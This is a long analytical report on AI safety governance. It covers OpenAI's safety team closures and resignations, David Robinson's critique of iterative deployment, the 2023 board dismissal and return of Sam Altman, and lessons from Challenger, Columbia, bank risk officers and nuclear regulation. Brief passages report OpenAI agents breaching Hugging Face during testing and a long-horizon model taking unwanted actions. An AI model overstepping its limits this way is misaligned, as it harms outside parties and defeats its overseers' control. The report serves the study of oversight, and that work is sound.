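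The Astra decision shows how awkward the comparison can be for whoever slows down first. Axios described OpenAI as having blinked. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had published a 186-page risk report days earlier and argued that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. It also reported that both companies were preparing to list on the stock market. Anthropic may well have been right, since a company with better safeguards can reasonably move faster. But an OpenAI executive who wanted to launch could have cited Anthropic's position as a reason not to wait, and OpenAI's head of safety could not have inspected Anthropic's safeguards to respond. OpenAI slowed the release anyway, so competition does not always prevent a delay.

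### A reporting line that ends with the person being checked

A head of safety usually reports to the executives whose plans they are supposed to question. Those executives set the safety team's budget and can reassign its staff or shut it down. Financial auditors face a similar problem, so they commonly report to a committee of directors instead of the finance chief.

Leike, who co-led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned after disagreeing with the company's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point. On 17 May 2024, days after the launch of GPT-4o, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) also quotes the farewell message of his co-lead, Sutskever, who gave the public quite a different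 impression of OpenAI by saying he was confident it would build AGI that was safe and beneficial.

The Blaze reported that Altman responded to Leike's criticism by agreeing that "we have a lot more to do" and saying that the company was committed to doing it. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Less than two weeks later, it announced the Safety and Security Committee, whose first task was to spend 90 days evaluating OpenAI's safety processes, according to *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024). Altman, whose leadership Leike had criticised, helped to run that review.

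Two more teams closed in the next two years. In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded AGI Readiness, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI. Its leader, Brundage, resigned after more than six years at OpenAI. Brundage said the company was not ready, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment, which Gizmodo called an apparent successor to Superalignment. Its leader, Josh Achiam, became "chief futurist" and resigned that July, four days before the news of Heidecke's departure.

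When OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, its researchers could continue their work elsewhere in the company. The team's leaders had already resigned, and the closure was partly a result of their leaving. Gizmodo, which joked about the turnover among safety leaders, still found no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting safety procedures to launch products faster. The number of people working on safety is more informative than the number of teams. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former researcher who revealed the Bing test, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had worked on the safety of future AGI and that resignations had reduced them to about 16. Kokotajlo is a critic of the company, and his count left out staff who worked on the safety of current products.

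There is also a reasonable argument against having a separate safety team. Hyperdimensional's *On AI Alignment and 'Superalignment'* suggests that such teams encourage an "us vs. them" attitude between safety staff and everyone else. It cites Sidney Dekker, a researcher on industrial safety, who has written that safety bureaucracies can turn an ethical duty of the people doing the work into paperwork for people who don't do it. Engineers who feel responsible for safety may well find more problems than a small group that sees the model at the end. But those engineers answer to the manager who wants to launch. When OpenAI spreads a safety team across the company, it may improve the everyday work but lose the one person senior enough to tell the chief executive to wait.

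### What responsible-AI staff told researchers

Most accounts of the OpenAI cases come from people who left after a disagreement. Interview studies cover people who were still in the job, and three of these studies appeared before the departures of 2024, so those departures could not have influenced the answers. The interviewees worked mainly on fairness, privacy and similar harms, under the label of AI ethics or responsible AI.

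*Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) draws on interviews with people in Silicon Valley whose employers had made them responsible for ethics. Their companies trusted talented engineers to make good decisions, expected a technical fix for most problems, and treated the market as the limit on what they could do. To be heard, these "ethics owners" had to present a concern in those terms, for example as a new tool or a risk to revenue. Harm to people who will never be customers is hard to present as a risk to revenue, and the company in the invented example also leaves this kind of harm out of its calculations.

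For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang, Cramer and colleagues conducted semi-structured interviews with 26 practitioners from 19 organisations. Much of the responsible AI work they heard about started only after bad publicity or outside pressure. Many interviewees did this work on top of their official jobs, and it did not count towards their performance ratings.

The closest match to the AI companies' disputes is *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin, Smart and colleagues, 2023), which is based on interviews with 25 people working on AI ethics in the technology industry. It describes three obstacles: companies put product launches ahead of ethics, they rewarded what they could measure and ethics was hard to measure, and they reorganised often, which broke up the working relationships that staff relied on. The third obstacle suggests that closing and merging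 teams does some damage even if nobody loses a job, because a safety specialist in a new department has to find out again which engineers will listen. People who raised problems also took a personal risk, particularly if they came from marginalised backgrounds.

These samples are small, and people who agree to talk about a frustrating job may be more frustrated than their colleagues. The studies also include little from the executives' side. Readers can use them to understand how these obstacles work, but not to estimate reliably how often a safety objection fails.

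### David Robinson's argument against trial and error

David Robinson published an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, just after resigning from OpenAI. He had spent three and a half years at the company and had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's name for releasing a system, watching for problems and improving the safeguards in response. Robinson called this trial and error and wrote that it "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

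The first step of the argument is hard to dispute. A company that learns from failures has to have some, and small risks add up. If each launch carried the invented 1 per cent risk of an accident, the chance of at least one accident would be about 11 per cent over 12 launches and 63 per cent over 100. Robinson's second step is that the failures get larger as the systems become more capable. Past some size, a failure does too much harm to be an acceptable way to learn. Robinson pointed to a case in which OpenAI's own agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and asked readers to imagine agents that behaved like ransomware gangs and locked hospitals' computer systems.

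Robinson wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, with layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). He did not think new laws would be enough, and also called for a new science of controlling autonomous systems. He described his former colleagues as smart and hard-working, and blamed a company that "sprints from one launch to the next". In an interview for *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026), he said OpenAI's culture was broken.

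An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. The spokesperson also said OpenAI was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. That last claim counters Robinson's second step, because failures need not grow if safeguards improve as fast as the models do. In the same week, OpenAI shelved an Astra launch after the model failed the company's own safety tests, which supports its case that it catches some problems before release. But the Hugging Face breach supports Robinson's case, because the agents got out during testing, before there was any launch to stop.

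Robinson's job gave him a close view of what OpenAI knew about each model when it launched. But his essay is mainly an argument about a method, and the coverage of it mentions no particular launch where executives overruled the safety staff.

### The case for the executive

Safety staff can also make expensive mistakes. If the true chance of an accident in the invented example were 0.1 per cent, the month's delay would prevent $50 million of expected harm at a cost of $200 million. A head of safety is also biased towards caution, because people will blame them for an accident but rarely for delaying a useful product. GPT-2 is the usual example of too much caution. OpenAI initially withheld the full model but released it within the year, and it did little of the damage the company had feared, although nobody could have been sure of that beforehand.

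Waiting can also be dangerous. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in September 2026 that the world would need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and protect against rogue agents. If attackers already have capable models, delaying a better defensive model by a month also harms people, and the invented example leaves out that harm. But in the same statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), Pachocki wrote that the need for defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

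The executive's best argument is that use reveals faults that tests miss. In July 2026, OpenAI reported giving some staff access to a model trained to work on long tasks. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and staff saw failures that the company's existing tests had not detected. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concludes that the episode strengthened the case for iterative deployment, because no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

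That is a good reason to let people use a model before the company fully understands it, but a weaker reason to launch it to the public on a fixed date. OpenAI learned about these failures from a small group of its own employees and could shut off the model when it needed to. A head of safety who accepts the executive's argument can still ask the company to start each model with a small group of users, monitor it closely, and set no public launch date until the staff have stopped finding new kinds of failure.

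## What happened when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive?

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Four days later it agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. Unlike a head of safety, who can only advise a chief executive, a board can dismiss one, and these events tested whether directors could use that power at a leading AI company.

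### A board with no duty to investors

The board belonged to a nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., which controlled the business that sold ChatGPT. The nonprofit's 2015 articles of incorporation, a trial exhibit listed by The Verge, state that it is "not organized for the private gain of any person". When OpenAI began raising money from investors in 2019, the nonprofit's directors stayed in charge. In announcing the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) said their fundamental responsibility was to advance its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Most of the board were independent directors, who held no equity. Microsoft had invested $13 billion, according to Fortune (2024), but had no vote on the board.

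David Schizer, Musk's expert witness, testified that a nonprofit has no owners and that its directors owe loyalty to its mission. He said they could properly dismiss a chief executive who was not advancing that mission, Piedmont Exedra reported. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors, told the court that OpenAI's structure was meant to resist pressure from investors but depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed.

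By the autumn of 2023 the board had six members. Altman was one, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, chaired it. The others were the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors: McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. To outvote Altman and Brockman, the other four all had to agree.

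That majority was recent and might not have lasted. Several directors had left earlier in the year, and Sutskever said in his deposition that he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The directors were also arguing about whom to add. According to extracts published in Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, Toner testified that Altman had contributed to a deadlock over appointing an AI safety expert and had generally proposed people from commercial startups. In April 2023 Altman had suggested that D'Angelo leave because of a conflict of interest, but Toner thought the conflict did not meet the standard the board had agreed on. One or two new directors could have ended the majority, so the four had a reason to act quickly.

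### What Sutskever and Murati gave the other directors

Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had first complained to Altman himself. In a document dated 30 September 2022, she wrote that constant panic about projects and people "generates chaos and churn", and asked him to raise his concerns with her directly. Field reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that she apparently shared the document with him.

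Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote and had discussed it with Murati "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Toner testified that the process leading to the dismissal began when Sutskever contacted her with his concerns. The independent directors then asked him for evidence, and he wrote the 52-page memo that later became an exhibit in the trial. On its first page he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another, and he thought the board should dismiss him.

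Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the directors' discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". He also wrote a critical memo about Brockman.

The evidence in the Altman memo was narrower than its length suggests. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and so did some of the stories. One was that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run. Murati had heard this from another executive, and Sutskever did not check it with that executive. The memo named several people whom the directors might want to question, but Sutskever had not questioned them. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He also knew of no discussion among the directors about questioning them.

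The directors had some evidence of their own. Toner had checked the approvals of the three GPT-4 features herself. D'Angelo had heard questions about OpenAI's startup fund at a dinner, and his enquiries led the board to discover that Altman owned it. Altman said he did not benefit from the fund, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. But he sat on the board as a supposedly independent director, and Toner testified that he should have disclosed his interest.

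### From the dismissal to the return

The four directors signed the decision on 16 November and told Altman in a video call the next day. In public they said only that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and they gave no example. They made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chair, expecting him to stay at the company, but he resigned.

The directors were just as reluctant to explain themselves inside OpenAI. At one meeting, Murati and other executives gave them 30 minutes to explain the dismissal or resign, and said the executive team would otherwise quit. Sutskever described a meeting at which the executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, contrary to its mission, and Toner replied that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. Her reply was a defensible description of the board's duties, because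 a nonprofit that exists to benefit humanity may have to give up a business that no longer does. But she was talking to people whose jobs and savings depended on that business. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he did not think the situation was that extreme.

The directors also discussed a merger under which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed the idea, and in his recollection Toner was the most supportive. The talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

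McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were telephoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered jobs to both men and to any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them. As interim chief executive, Murati moved to rehire Altman, according to Fortune (2023). The board replaced her on the night of 19 November with Emmett Shear, who had run the video-streaming company Twitch.

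Employees responded with a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft if Altman did not return. More than 750 people, nearly the whole company, signed it within days. Altman and Murati had discussed by text message when to send it to the board, so the protest was partly coordinated, though employees still chose to sign.

Sutskever signed too. According to Keach Hagey's 2025 account, he had expected employees to cheer the dismissal, but he corrected this in his deposition, saying he had not expected them to feel strongly either way. He said he changed sides because he "thought that OpenAI would be destroyed". He owned about $4 billion of vested OpenAI shares at the time, but denied worrying about losing them. His motive is hard to judge from outside because saving the company would also protect his shares.

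On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined. Altman regained his board seat the following March. Microsoft, an investor without a vote on the old board, influenced the choice of the new one. Nadella testified that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors and vetoed at least two, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, though he called Microsoft's input suggestions.

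### Murati's role on both sides

In November 2023 Murati appeared to be one of Altman's most important supporters, and her signature was the first on the employees' letter. Fortune (2024) repeated a New York Times report that the board had partly relied on her criticism of him. Testimony and text messages released in 2026 show that she had also supplied most of the material for Sutskever's memo.

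They are also evidence that the board explained its decision to at least one person. Early on 20 November, Murati texted Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive. By then she knew their case and had provided part of it, but she did not defend it to the staff. Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team that her own conversations with the directors had helped bring about the dismissal. Murati had told the board that she did not want to remain interim chief executive unless it could make the decision legitimate. Toner thought that this depended largely on Murati, who had been waiting to see how events would turn out and did not realize how much she could influence them.

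Murati's behaviour is easier to understand if she wanted Altman to change rather than leave. She testified that she had been asking him to lead clearly and stop undermining her. An executive can document a boss's faults for the board and still think dismissing him would ruin the company. The directors should have found out whether she wanted him to leave before they put her in charge.

### The law firm's review

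In December 2023 a committee of two new directors, Taylor and Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024 but not the report itself, as OODA Loop (2024) noted.

According to OpenAI's summary, the board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, security, the pace of development or the company's finances. The law firm found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had acted hastily, without warning key stakeholders, holding a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns.

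The finding about discretion means the board was allowed to dismiss Altman, and the finding about his conduct means it was also allowed to keep him, so each side can cite one in its support. The firm concluded that the board's public statement had accurately described its reasons. That makes it unlikely that the directors were hiding another motive, but it does not show whether Altman had misled them. The summary omits what caused the loss of trust, which readers would need to know to judge the dismissal.

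McCauley doubted that Taylor could be impartial about Altman, who had proposed him as a director. She recalled that Taylor himself had mentioned his long acquaintance with Altman as a possible conflict. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to question the independence of either Taylor or Summers. OpenAI could have answered McCauley's doubt by publishing the report with confidential passages removed.

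### Safety, candour or personal trust?

McCauley agreed in her deposition that six incidents had contributed to the decision. Three were the disputes over the Deployment Safety Board: the Indian test, the three GPT-4 features and the claimed exemption for GPT-4 Turbo. The fourth was Altman's failure to tell the directors about ChatGPT before its release. The other two were the deadlock over a safety expert and Altman's claim that McCauley had said Toner should obviously leave the board, which McCauley said was false.

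This list can be reconciled with the law firm's conclusion that product safety was not the reason for the dismissal. The directors complained that they could not rely on what Altman told them, including about safety reviews, not that OpenAI had released a dangerous model. A board that cannot rely on what its chief executive says about safety has a safety problem even if every model is harmless, because it would not know if one were dangerous.

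There were also personal quarrels. In October 2023 Toner had co-written a paper that mentioned criticism of OpenAI's safety protections. Altman complained to her about it because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 7*. Sutskever also disliked the paper and at one point supported removing her from the board. He had his own grievance against Altman, who he said had told him and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. OpenAI's lawyer hinted at another motive by asking Sutskever about Toner's connections to people at Anthropic. The merger talks make that a fair question, but they took place after the vote, so they are weak evidence of the directors' motives.

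The board's doubts about Altman's candour best explain the dismissal, because they connect the safety disputes with the complaints about management and match both the board's original statement and the later testimony. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour. Altman told the court that there had been misunderstandings and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

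At least one of the board's grounds needed more checking. Toner testified that OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo without a review by the Deployment Safety Board, but Murati testified that she had made sure the model went through that review. The directors could have asked for the review documents before they voted.

### Why the board lost

The directors' silence left employees to judge the dismissal without the evidence for it. The directors may have wanted to protect Murati, whose screenshots they were relying on, but they could have told staff about other incidents. Altman had wrongly reported two safety approvals, had not disclosed his ownership of the startup fund, and had not told the board about ChatGPT, which Toner discovered from screenshots on Twitter. Many employees might still have wanted Altman back, but they would have had to weigh those facts.

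The board had also done little to prepare for the reaction. Nadella called the dismissal "amateur city" and said he never got a clear explanation of the alleged lack of candour. Sutskever blamed haste, inexperience and poor legal advice. The directors kept their plan secret because they feared that Altman would stop them if he found out, but this meant they couldn't win over staff and investors before the vote. They could at least have asked Murati to commit to the decision, since she already knew about the complaints.

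Employees had a lot of money at stake. While Microsoft was discussing whether to hire them, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, estimated that paying for their shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's. The lower figure averages about $33 million each for 750 people, though the real holdings were surely very unequal. The dismissal also put in doubt a share sale that employees were waiting for, which was led by the investment firm Thrive Capital and valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

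Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to resign believable, since they would have somewhere to go together. Microsoft also had extensive rights to OpenAI's technology, except for AGI, according to a filing by Musk's lawyers. If the directors had held out, they might have kept control of a nonprofit with few researchers while the work continued at a company they could not oversee.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed the letter because she expected Microsoft to care less about safety and thought Altman's return was the best way to keep OpenAI together, according to Sarkariforms. By signing, she did not endorse how Altman had treated the board, and the number of signatures does not measure how many employees thought he had been honest.

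### Poor execution and the limits of formal power

Better preparation could have prevented several of these problems. The directors could have investigated the disputed incidents, heard Altman's reply, chosen an interim chief executive who supported the decision and given staff a written explanation. Nobody can tell from one case whether these steps would have been enough. Campbell's testimony suggests that a believable plan for keeping OpenAI independent would have won over some of the people who signed, but employees would still have had valuable shares and an offer from Microsoft.

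Those two pressures would also affect a competent board. A nonprofit can deny investors a vote but still depend on their money, and it can bar directors from owning shares while its staff own billions of dollars' worth. Any board planning to overrule a chief executive therefore needs a way to keep the company running if the staff side with the executive.

Dismissing the chief executive was also a much harder test than delaying a launch would have been. The directors could have ordered OpenAI to hold back one model until they had seen its review documents. That would have threatened few people's jobs or shares, and Altman would have had to obey or openly defy the board.

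## What makes a safety officer's objection count in other industries?

An objection can stop a launch without anyone having to dismiss the chief executive. People in spaceflight, banking and nuclear power have spent decades trying to give objections this power, usually after a disaster, and their record is much longer than that of the AI companies.

### The night before the Challenger launch

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, learned that Challenger would launch the next morning at about 26°F (−3°C). The joints in the boosters had rubber O-ring seals, which stiffened in the cold. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared using a cold O-ring to pushing a brick into a crack that needed a sponge.

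On a conference call that evening, Thiokol advised NASA not to launch with O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. According to testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Thiokol's programme manager, Joseph Kilminster, said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection, so at first Thiokol had, in effect, a veto.

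The engineers' evidence had gaps. Soot had leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F as well as on the coldest flight, so temperature could not be the only cause. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had leaked much more, but he had no data to quantify the danger. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights under the old rules.

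Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they could see that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, then asked Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers made the decision, and Kilminster went back on the line to recommend a launch. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

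Lund later said that Thiokol normally had to prove it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Witnesses disagreed about how much NASA had pressured Thiokol. Boisjoly felt strong pressure, Mason said NASA's comments made little difference to him, and Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider. Either way, the veto belonged to Thiokol's managers, and NASA, their customer, was on the telephone and wanted to launch. The engineers could argue with their managers but could not stop them from withdrawing the objection.

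The dispute also never reached the people who made the final decision. Late that night Mulloy spoke to Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, about bad weather in the booster recovery area. He did not mention the argument with Thiokol, because he thought it was a matter for his own level and had been resolved. The commission concluded that the decision-makers would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. That conclusion is easier to reach after a disaster, but telling Aldrich would have taken a few minutes. NASA could have required its managers to pass on any recommendation against launching, even if the contractor had since withdrawn it.

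### How accepted faults became normal

The engineers were also arguing against years of earlier decisions. The Presidential Commission found that NASA and Thiokol were slow to see that the joint's design was faulty, did not correct it once they knew, and in the end came to accept the danger as a normal part of flying. Since 1982 NASA had listed the O-rings as parts with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In 1985, after a flight returned with a damaged seal, Mulloy placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for six flights in a row. Aldrich and his superior did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

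In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published on the tenth anniversary of the disaster, the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the gradual acceptance of worsening faults the normalisation of deviance. A part behaves in a way its designers did not expect. Engineers investigate, decide there is still a margin of safety, and the next flight returns safely. Everyone now expects the fault, so engineers compare the next, slightly worse one with the last one they accepted instead of with the original design. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses Vaughan's book.

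In Vaughan's account, the people involved mostly followed NASA's rules and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. This makes the process harder to catch than misconduct, because no single step looks like a breach. It also helps explain why Mulloy did not call Aldrich about the O-rings, since a manager who thinks seal damage is normal has little reason to report it.

Twenty-four safe flights are only weak evidence of safety. If each launch had a 4 per cent chance of disaster, there would still be a 38 per cent chance of 24 safe flights in a row.

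### Columbia and the independent technical authority

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing seven more astronauts. A piece of foam had struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how, over 22 years, managers came to see foam strikes as a maintenance problem. During the flight, they declined to authorise images of the damage because they thought the images were unnecessary.

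The board traced much of the trouble to how NASA funded its safety staff. After Challenger, NASA had set up a safety office at its headquarters, but the safety staff at its field centres still got most of their funding from the programmes they checked. Each programme "bought" safety services, so its managers influenced how much scrutiny it received. One official at the Johnson Space Center advised the shuttle programme on safety and also ran a pre-launch review for headquarters, so he had to assess his own work. The US General Accounting Office had criticised the funding arrangement in 1990, but NASA had not changed it.

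The board recommended an independent technical authority that alone could waive technical standards, according to the text reproduced by Spaceflight Now. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and, as NASA quotes the board, it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. Under this arrangement, Mulloy could not have waived his own launch constraint six times, and the shuttle's managers could not have decided by themselves that foam strikes were routine.

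The board took its models from outside NASA. Naval Reactors, which runs the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program, had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Its director serves for at least eight years. Its leaders ask for minority opinions, and if nobody offers one, managers have to examine the issue critically themselves. Naval Reactors had also done more to teach its people about the Challenger accident than NASA had done to teach its own engineers, training more than 5,000 since 1996.

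Another of the board's examples was the Aerospace Corporation, which has its own laboratories and independently checks the US Air Force's launches from the design stage onwards. Those launches failed 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial launches. The gap does not measure the effect of independence, because the rockets and budgets may also have differed and the board chose organisations with good records. But the example does show that an organisation with an independent check can still launch.

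### Risk officers at HBOS and Lehman Brothers

Much like an AI company's head of safety, a bank's risk officer has to tell profitable colleagues that they are taking too much risk. Paul Moore was head of regulatory risk at HBOS, a large British bank, until its chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him in 2004. In 2009, after HBOS had needed a rescue, Moore told a parliamentary committee that he had warned the board that the bank was growing too fast and that its sales culture was out of balance with its controls. He said he had lost his job for raising these concerns, and that his replacement came from sales and had no background in risk management.

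Crosby rejected the allegation but resigned as deputy chairman of Britain's financial regulator the day after it became public. HBOS had asked the accounting firm KPMG to investigate Moore's complaint at the time, and KPMG did not uphold it. KPMG was also the bank's auditor, which made it a poor choice for an independent inquiry. Moore's warnings only partly match the causes of the bank's collapse. He worked mainly on regulation and sales practices, while HBOS lost most heavily on corporate lending and depended too much on short-term funding.

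At Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank that failed in September 2008, chief risk officer Madelyn Antoncic opposed the growth of lending for corporate takeovers. In 2007 the bank gave her job to its former finance chief and moved her to a post dealing with regulators. She kept a senior title throughout, but her warnings were no longer part of decisions about risk. Lehman also exceeded its own risk limits and raised them. Anton Valukas, the examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court, criticised some of these decisions but treated them as business judgments, not as grounds for suing the executives.

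### Do stronger risk officers make banks safer?

Few people write about the risk officers whom executives ignored without any harm to the bank, so cases like these cannot settle the question. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, compared 72 listed American bank holding companies, which held 78 per cent of the banking system's assets in 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they scored the strength of each bank's risk management using six measures:

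- whether the bank had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether they were among the five best-paid executives
- how their pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the risk committee had worked in finance
- whether the committee met more often than average

The researchers combined these into one index using principal component analysis, a statistical method, so they did not have to decide how much each measure should count.

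They compared the index with tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year. It averaged 4.7 per cent across all banks and years. When a bank's index was one standard deviation higher, its tail risk the next year was 5.4 per cent lower, or 13.2 per cent lower when they compared each bank only with itself over time. For an average bank, that would be a useful but modest reduction in losses on its worst days, from 4.7 per cent to about 4.4 or 4.1 per cent.

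The results look stronger for the crisis years of 2007 and 2008. Banks whose index had been one standard deviation higher before the crisis had 10.6 per cent lower tail risk, and their return on assets was higher by 89 per cent of the average for those years. Ellul and Yerramilli warn against relying on these magnitudes because the comparison does not control for lasting differences between banks.

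The main difficulty is that a cautious bank may choose both safer loans and a powerful risk officer. One sign of this is that banks that did badly in the 1998 Russian financial crisis did not strengthen their risk management more than other banks afterwards. Comparing a bank with itself over time removes the effect of a permanently cautious culture, but not the effect of directors who become worried, cut the bank's risks and promote the risk officer in the same year.

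To deal with this, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000, since those banks' decisions should not directly affect the bank's own risk years later. A higher index was still linked to lower risk, although banks of similar size may also face similar regulators and markets, which weakens the test. They concluded that changes in banks' appetite for risk could not entirely explain their results, but they could not establish which part of the index mattered. Neither the risk officer's relative pay nor the quality of board oversight, tested separately, had a significant link to tail risk within the same bank over time.

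Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, compared banks by whom their risk officer reported to. Their full sample had 372 banks, but they had this information for only about 85, mostly larger ones. Between July 2007 and December 2008, banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly better share returns and returns on equity than the others, while those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did significantly worse. Most of the other risk-governance measures they tested made no significant difference.

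Aebi and colleagues used reporting lines from 2006, so the crisis cannot have caused those arrangements. But a careful board might insist on hearing from the risk officer directly and also keep the bank out of trouble in other ways, and they had no statistical means of separating the effect of the reporting line from the effect of the board's general care. They also measured losses to shareholders, which can differ a good deal from harm to the public.

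The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allowed a better test of cause and effect. It required listed American banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer. In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) studied 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. They compared banks that the law forced to change with banks that already complied, and banks just above each threshold with banks just below it. Neither the committee nor the officer reduced risk, and one comparison gave weak evidence that appointing a risk officer increased it.

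One possible reason is that risk officers can make colleagues feel safer than they are. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) argues that chief risk officers encouraged banks to buy new and untested derivatives. The derivatives appealed to the officers because they wanted the best return for a given level of risk. Their appointment may also have made other managers feel freer to take risks, because someone else was now looking after risk.

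These findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Balasubramanyan and colleagues tested whether having a risk officer helps, while the two earlier studies measured the officer's status or independence. A bank can obey the law by giving someone the title but very little power. The evidence therefore gives little reason to be reassured by the fact that a company has a head of safety. It gives moderate reason to prefer one who reports to the board, though nobody has shown that the reporting line itself causes the better results.

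### The nuclear regulator's process for disagreement

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects American reactors, has a formal procedure for staff to challenge its technical decisions. In the Differing Professional Opinions process, an employee who has failed to persuade their managers sets out the disagreement in writing, and a panel of three reviews the case. The panel's members should have relevant expertise and, ideally, come from outside the employee's chain of command. The employee can suggest candidates for one of the seats. The panel reports to a senior manager, who has to give the employee a written decision. The employee can appeal that decision to a higher official.

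*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends this process as a model for a possible government AI project. The process also lets employees stay anonymous by having a surrogate represent them, though in a specialised field colleagues may still recognise whose argument it is.

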